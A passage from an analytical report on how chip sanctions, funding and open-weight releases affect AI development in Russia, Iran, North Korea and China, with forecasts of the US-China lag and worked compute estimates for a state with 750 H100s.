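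Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, while OpenAI alone raised over $6 billion. Valery Babushkin, a machine-learning author whom Mironenko quotes, thinks Russia is about a generation and a half behind and that high interest rates have worsened the lag. Sanctions and war spending both contribute to those rates, so the rates are not a separate cause.

The economist Aleksei Kiselev puts more weight on institutions. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), he notes that research spending as a share of Russian GDP has barely changed since 2010, long before the chip embargo. He argues that weak property rights and courts keep Russian inventions from becoming large businesses. This helps explain why Russia has no equivalent of OpenAI, with its billions in private capital. It explains less about the difference from China, where the state is also powerful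 but companies have built models near the frontier.

Censorship probably harms the product more than the underlying model. Researchers at Ghent University found YandexGPT and GigaChat to be the most politically censored of 14 models, including Chinese ones, according to Ynetnews' *Russia and Belarus unveil censored 'patriotic AI' to rival the West*. Mironenko reports that Sber's filter was so strict that the GigaChat bot was unusable. Refusals lose votes on Arena, so censorship may explain part of the poor ranking there, but refusals have little to do with low scores in mathematics or programming.

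A lack of money and staff, along with weak institutions, would probably have kept Russia well behind the frontier even with free access to chips. Russia was already a small developer of language models, and sanctions made it smaller. The sanctions seem to matter more in 2026 than they did in 2024.

### From running a model to training one

The Russian models show how much the hardware requirement depends on the task. The table assumes H100s at 35% of their 16-bit peak, except for Grok 4, where it uses Epoch AI's estimate:

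| Task | H100-hours | Time on one server with 8 chips | Time on 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt Qwen3-32B, as T-Bank did | 6,200 | 1 month | 3 hours |
| Train GigaChat-A3B | 150,000 | 2 years | 3 days |
| Train GigaChat 3 Ultra | 2.4 million | 35 years | 7 weeks |
| Train Grok 4 | 246 million | 3,500 years | 14 years |

The longest training times are only theoretical, because a single server could not hold the larger models in memory while training them. Running a finished model takes still less hardware. T-Bank's public demonstration serves about 20 people at once from a single H100.

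A country with a handful of servers can have a good assistant in its own language within weeks of a new open-weight release, if it has engineers who know how to adapt the model. With a few thousand chips, it can train a model like DeepSeek-V3 itself, as Sber apparently did. A training run the size of Grok 4's would have occupied Russia's entire estimated stock of chips for between seven months and nearly three years.

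Adapting open weights gives better results for the money than training from scratch, but it depends on what Alibaba and DeepSeek choose to release. Nobody can withdraw weights that Russian companies have already downloaded, but if new releases stopped, those companies would have to keep improving an ageing base or train a replacement. Sber would be better prepared for that than T-Bank. This is the best practical argument for training from scratch, which takes hundreds of times as much compute and may not produce a better model.

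### Iran and North Korea

The models above are all Russian, and their scores and lag cannot be assumed to apply to Iran or North Korea. Like Russia, both countries face American chip controls and lack the case-by-case route to the H200 that China has.

According to bne IntelliNews, Kiselev draws a parallel with Iran in the 2010s, when sanctions encouraged Iranian equivalents of Amazon and Uber and members of the elite then seized the successful ones. A successful Iranian AI company might face the same risk, but the episode is not evidence about Iranian language models.

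This report leaves open what models Iran and North Korea have built and how good they are. To assess a model from either country, an outsider would need to know its base model and size, and to test its weights or at least a working service. An official announcement of a national model is not enough. Even Sber's claim to first place on MERA, which came with downloadable weights and published scores, gave a misleading impression of how the preview compared with DeepSeek's model.

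How fast Iran or North Korea could build a competitive model depends on the chips and engineers it has. A competent team with one server of eight H100s could adapt a 32-billion-parameter model in about a month, or in a little over three months with eight of the older A100s. The team would get most of the base model's ability, as T-Bank did. Training something comparable to GigaChat 3 Ultra would take at least a thousand such chips for several months, along with engineers to keep them running. Being able to download Qwen doesn't show whether either country has a cluster of that size.

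## Forecasts and worked estimates of the time needed

Most forecasts about Chinese AI concern either the chance that a Chinese company takes the lead or the size of the American lead in some future year. They are little help in estimating how long a country with only a few hundred chips would need. A rough estimate for such a country has to be calculated from its hardware and the measured rates of efficiency gain.

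### Whether a Chinese company will lead

On 10 January 2026, leading figures from several Chinese AI companies met in Beijing, where the moderator asked for the probability that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years (January 2029 to January 2031). Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, answered "I think it's 20%" and called that already very optimistic, according to the translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). News reports gave a slightly lower figure, possibly because of differences in translation. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gives "less than 20 percent", and Liu's *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* quotes "Below 20 percent". Liu also reports that Lin thought 20% was generous.

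Lin was estimating the chance of leading, not of staying close. His main reason was compute. He thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much as China, and said that American companies put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation of models, while his own company uses most of its compute to serve customers.

Yao Shunyu of Tencent, formerly of OpenAI, called the probability "quite high" without giving a number. He thought it depended partly on whether China could make its own lithography machines, and more on whether enough researchers would take risks on unproven ideas. He said Chinese developers can usually reproduce a method within months once someone has shown that it works. That is a good reason to expect a short lag, but it doesn't explain how a Chinese company would take the lead. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, thought the gap might even be widening, because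 most American models are closed and China's success with open models can give a false impression. All of these people know the Chinese laboratories well, but they also want more chips, and the moderator ended the discussion with an appeal for more investment and compute, so they had some reason not to sound too confident.

The security company Recorded Future had reached a similar conclusion in May 2025, in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*. It judged China unlikely to "sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030, though Chinese models might outperform American ones at times and in certain sectors.

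One prediction of a brief Chinese lead has come true if taken literally, but not under a stricter test. In October 2025, Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) predicted that within a year "A Chinese lab tops a global leaderboard". In July 2026, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, a page on the same prediction, requires first place on a major ranking of broad capability rather than a single subject, and that result has to survive routine updates. Kimi K3 fails this test because it came only third on the Artificial Analysis index.

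Other claims of parity have the same problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the performance gap between the two countries "has effectively closed" and that their models have traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. A forecast of parity is hard to score unless it names the ranking in advance, and it should rest on more than two measurements of the gap. NDTV quotes Srinivas Padmanabhuni, a technology executive, as saying that the open-source gap had shrunk from ten months to four and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by 18 points on the Artificial Analysis index that November, which suggests otherwise.

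### How large the American lead will be

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, puts China three to six months behind the United States through 2028. According to the project's *Why America Wins*, the scenario assumes that the United States and China roughly keep their 2024 shares of the world's advanced AI chips, about 75% and 15%, through 2027. It also assumes that from 2026 China gathers most of its chips into one national project with 10% of world compute, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%.

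The forecast lag has held up well so far. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best Chinese models of 2026 came out four to six months after an American model had reached their level, although CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is outside the range. The assumed Chinese share of chips also looks reasonable. ChinaTalk's median estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is 14% of the world total, or 9% without rentals. The scenario was wrong about the national project. In late 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai were still training separate models on separate clusters. China kept the lag short without concentrating its compute as the scenario assumed, so part of the reasoning behind the forecast was wrong.

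AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures has run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. The grade is for AI progress in general, but slower progress gives China more time to make chips before the period that the forecasters consider decisive. The AI Futures Project expects China to be able to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. It thinks a slight American lead in 2027 could shrink to almost nothing by 2030 with mediocre enforcement, but it expects a strong lead until 2035 or later with strict enforcement.

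Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028 if it closed the loopholes that allow smuggling, the use of foreign data centres and distillation, and that China would otherwise be only a few months behind. Anthropic gives no probability for either outcome, and it wrote the paper to argue for stricter controls.

The lag formula provides a check on those numbers. If the lag was about six months in mid-2026, it would have to grow by 2.4 months a year to reach 12 months at the end of 2028. With the growth rates used earlier, that happens if Chinese training compute triples every year while American compute grows fivefold. To reach 24 months, the lag would have to grow by 7.2 months a year, which is about what the formula gives if Chinese training compute stops growing. A 12-month lag is plausible under a well-enforced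 rule, but a 24-month lag probably needs some other cause as well, such as American companies using AI to speed up their own research.

Much of the timing depends on whether Huawei's chips can replace the ones that Chinese developers lose. In December 2026 the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of the leading Western developers. He expects the year to show how far developers can stretch their existing Nvidia chips and whether large Huawei systems can run for long periods without failing, but he does not predict parity in 2027.

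Experts disagree about the prospects of countries other than the United States and China. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts how widely the ability to develop frontier AI would spread by 2035. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that 46% expected it to stay with a few actors and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. They think the experts are split because some expect progress to keep depending on scale, while others expect breakthroughs that make frontier models small and cheap. Foreign policy experts have no special knowledge of which view of the technology is right.

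Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) are pessimistic in *Sovereign by necessity?*, concluding that small and middle powers can control how they run and deploy models but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They cite evidence that the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, a state whose budget covers a tenth of a frontier training run this year could cover only a twentieth to a thirty-fifth of one next year with the same budget.

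### How long a state with 750 H100s would wait

Suppose a state has 750 H100s, about as much computing power as the November 2026 rule lets a Chinese company use in a foreign data centre without a licence. It wants to train a model as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. These are the inputs:

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 750 H100s | Assumed |
| Peak speed per chip | 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second | Measured (manufacturer's rating) |
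| Share of peak speed achieved | 40% | Assumed; DeepSeek's reported hours imply about 35% |
| Length of the run | 90 days | Assumed |
| Training compute of DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations | Estimated; Epoch AI labels it "confident" |
| Training compute of GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations | Estimated; Epoch AI labels it "speculative" |
| Yearly efficiency gain | 3 to 60 | Estimated from past models |

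In 90 days the chips can do

750 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is about two thirds of what DeepSeek-V3 took. By Epoch AI's figure, GPT-5 took about 29 times as much. If the state never gets another chip and simply waits for better methods, the time from GPT-5's release until 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations are enough is

ln 29 / ln 3 ≈ 3.1 years at an efficiency gain of 3, and
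ln 29 / ln 60 ≈ 0.8 years at a gain of 60.

The state could therefore begin a successful run in about September 2028 at the slow rate, or could have begun one in June 2026 at the fast rate. It would then need three months for the run, plus time for post-training and for learning the new methods.

DeepSeek V4 Pro helps narrow this range. It came within a point of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index 8.5 months after GPT-5, and its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventh of the estimate for GPT-5. This implies a 15-fold efficiency gain per year, close to the MIRI median of 16. But the figure for V4 Pro leaves out post-training. If post-training took as many operations as pretraining, the gain was only about 5.6-fold per year. At gains of 5.6 to 15, the state would wait 15 to 23 months, until between November 2026 and July 2027. These dates assume that its engineers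 are as good as DeepSeek's, a demanding assumption for a country starting with 750 chips. They also assume that new methods save as much in small runs as in large ones, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods save less in small runs.

The estimate of GPT-5's training compute affects the wait more than the assumptions about the cluster do. If GPT-5 took three times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the wait at the threefold rate grows by exactly a year. Lowering the cluster's assumed share of peak speed from 40% to 35% adds about six weeks.

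The state could also train for longer. Let C be the compute needed on the day the target model came out, c the amount the cluster does in a year and t the length of the run in years. If the methods stay fixed once the run has begun, the model is finished

ln(C / ct) / ln k + t

years after the target's release. A longer run lets the state start earlier with worse methods, but also takes longer to finish. The total is smallest when t = 1 / ln k, which is 11 months at a gain of 3, a little over four months at 16 and three months at 60. At the threefold rate, an 11-month run would finish 2.8 years after GPT-5's release, compared with 3.3 years for a 90-day run. At the 60-fold rate, 90 days is already about the best choice, because a longer run would tie up the chips while better methods appeared.

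All of these figures are for matching a fixed target, GPT-5. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, the frontier would be about 43 points above GPT-5 by September 2028, compared with the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The state would have matched a three-year-old model while falling further behind the current ones.

### More chips, open weights and reinforcement learning

The next table changes one condition at a time. It gives the years from GPT-5's release until the state's hardware is sufficient, without the time for the run:

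| Case | Compute needed, as a multiple of the state's run | Gain of 3 a year | Gain of 16 a year | Gain of 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s | 29 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 7,500 H100s | 2.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 750 H100s, if reinforcement learning doubles GPT-5's total | 57 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Downloading DeepSeek V4 Pro | No pretraining | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Ten times as many chips would save 2.1 years if methods improve at the threefold rate, but only about seven months at the 60-fold rate. A cluster of 7,500 H100s is within the range of what Russia may own in total, though a country with a stock that size would have to use most of it for one training run.

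Open weights change the result much more. A state that downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro on its release had a model within a point of GPT-5 only 8.5 months after GPT-5 came out, without doing any pretraining. Adapting it on 40 billion tokens, as many as T-Bank used for T-pro, would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations. In theory, the 750 chips could do that in 11 hours. Even with much trial and error, the job should take weeks rather than years. The same chips would also be enough for eleven of the 64-chip systems that Moonshot gives as the minimum for running Kimi K3, so the state could serve a strong model too.

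A state with 750 chips could use the rest of its compute for reinforcement learning. Subtracting Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3 from the one for R1 leaves 6 × 10²³ operations for R1's post-training. The 750 chips could do this in about 23 days at 40% of peak speed, though a real run would probably take longer because generating long answers often uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. A state with few chips can therefore repeat the post-training of early 2025 on a much better base model.

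Estimates based on pretraining alone could be far too low for a state that wants to repeat the post-training of late 2026. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training would grow from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pretraining would fall from 67% to 7%. These shares cover all of the two companies' compute, including experiments, so they don't give the proportions for a single model. If a model were trained in the same proportions, pretraining would be a ninth of the total, and a state that planned its chips around the pretraining figure would underestimate the compute it needed by a factor of nine. That would add two years to the wait at the threefold rate and about six months at the 60-fold rate.

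The estimate for GPT-5 might already include much of its reinforcement learning, in which case the doubling in the table is too pessimistic. This uncertainty will probably be greater for newer targets, because leading companies now put more compute into reinforcement learning, the stage they publish least about.

### What would break the extrapolation

The efficiency rates come from a period when people did most of the research, companies and universities published many of their methods, and Chinese developers released strong models for free. All of this could change before 2028.

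Anthropic argues that a lead in compute will start to compound, because experiments to find better methods require chips and frontier models increasingly do the research themselves. The company with the most chips would therefore also improve its methods fastest. In a forecast by the AI Futures Project, AI systems increase the number of researchers a thousandfold, each as good as the best human, but progress becomes only about 25 times as fast because the researchers run short of compute for experiments. A country with the same AI researchers but far less compute would run short much sooner.

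The effect on a late entrant would depend on whether the new methods leaked. Suppose the leaders' methods began to improve ninefold a year instead of threefold. If everyone could use them, the 750-chip state would wait 1.5 years to match GPT-5 instead of 3.1. If the leaders kept the improvement to themselves and the follower's methods still improved threefold, the lag would grow by about 3.5 months a year even with equal growth in chips. The AI Futures Project expects leaks to continue, because people learn a lot from talking to a model, reading what its developer publishes and hiring the developer's staff. That seems right for the next year or two, but it is less certain if governments start to treat methods as military secrets.

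A decline in publishing would hurt small countries first. China has enough researchers and chips to rediscover many methods, but a state with 750 chips has to choose between running experiments and training its model. If the smaller state's efficiency gain fell to Patel and Han's 1.57 a year, the lowest of the estimates, it would take 7.4 years to reach GPT-5's level.

Fewer open releases would do even more damage, because they would remove the quickest route in the table. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models to themselves. Two months later Moonshot presented Kimi K3, then the best Chinese model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as an open model, so the trend is not yet clear. Woodward and Rogoyski call open weights a more capable hedge than people commonly assume, but also a more politically exposed one.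 Access to closed models is even less secure. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and a country that had relied on them would have lost access within days.

A pause at the frontier would shrink the lag if the followers kept going. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has accepted that this limits how much American companies can slow down. Qian quotes him as writing that if they slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

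Amodei's limit may be too strict. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, so a pause slightly longer than the lag would not automatically give China the lead. The 750-chip state might not catch up even during a very long pause. Training Grok 4 took about 217 times the compute the state can supply in 90 days, so matching that model would take 4.9 years at the threefold rate and 1.3 years at the 60-fold rate. If the leading companies also stopped their research during the pause, methods would improve more slowly, lengthening the wait.
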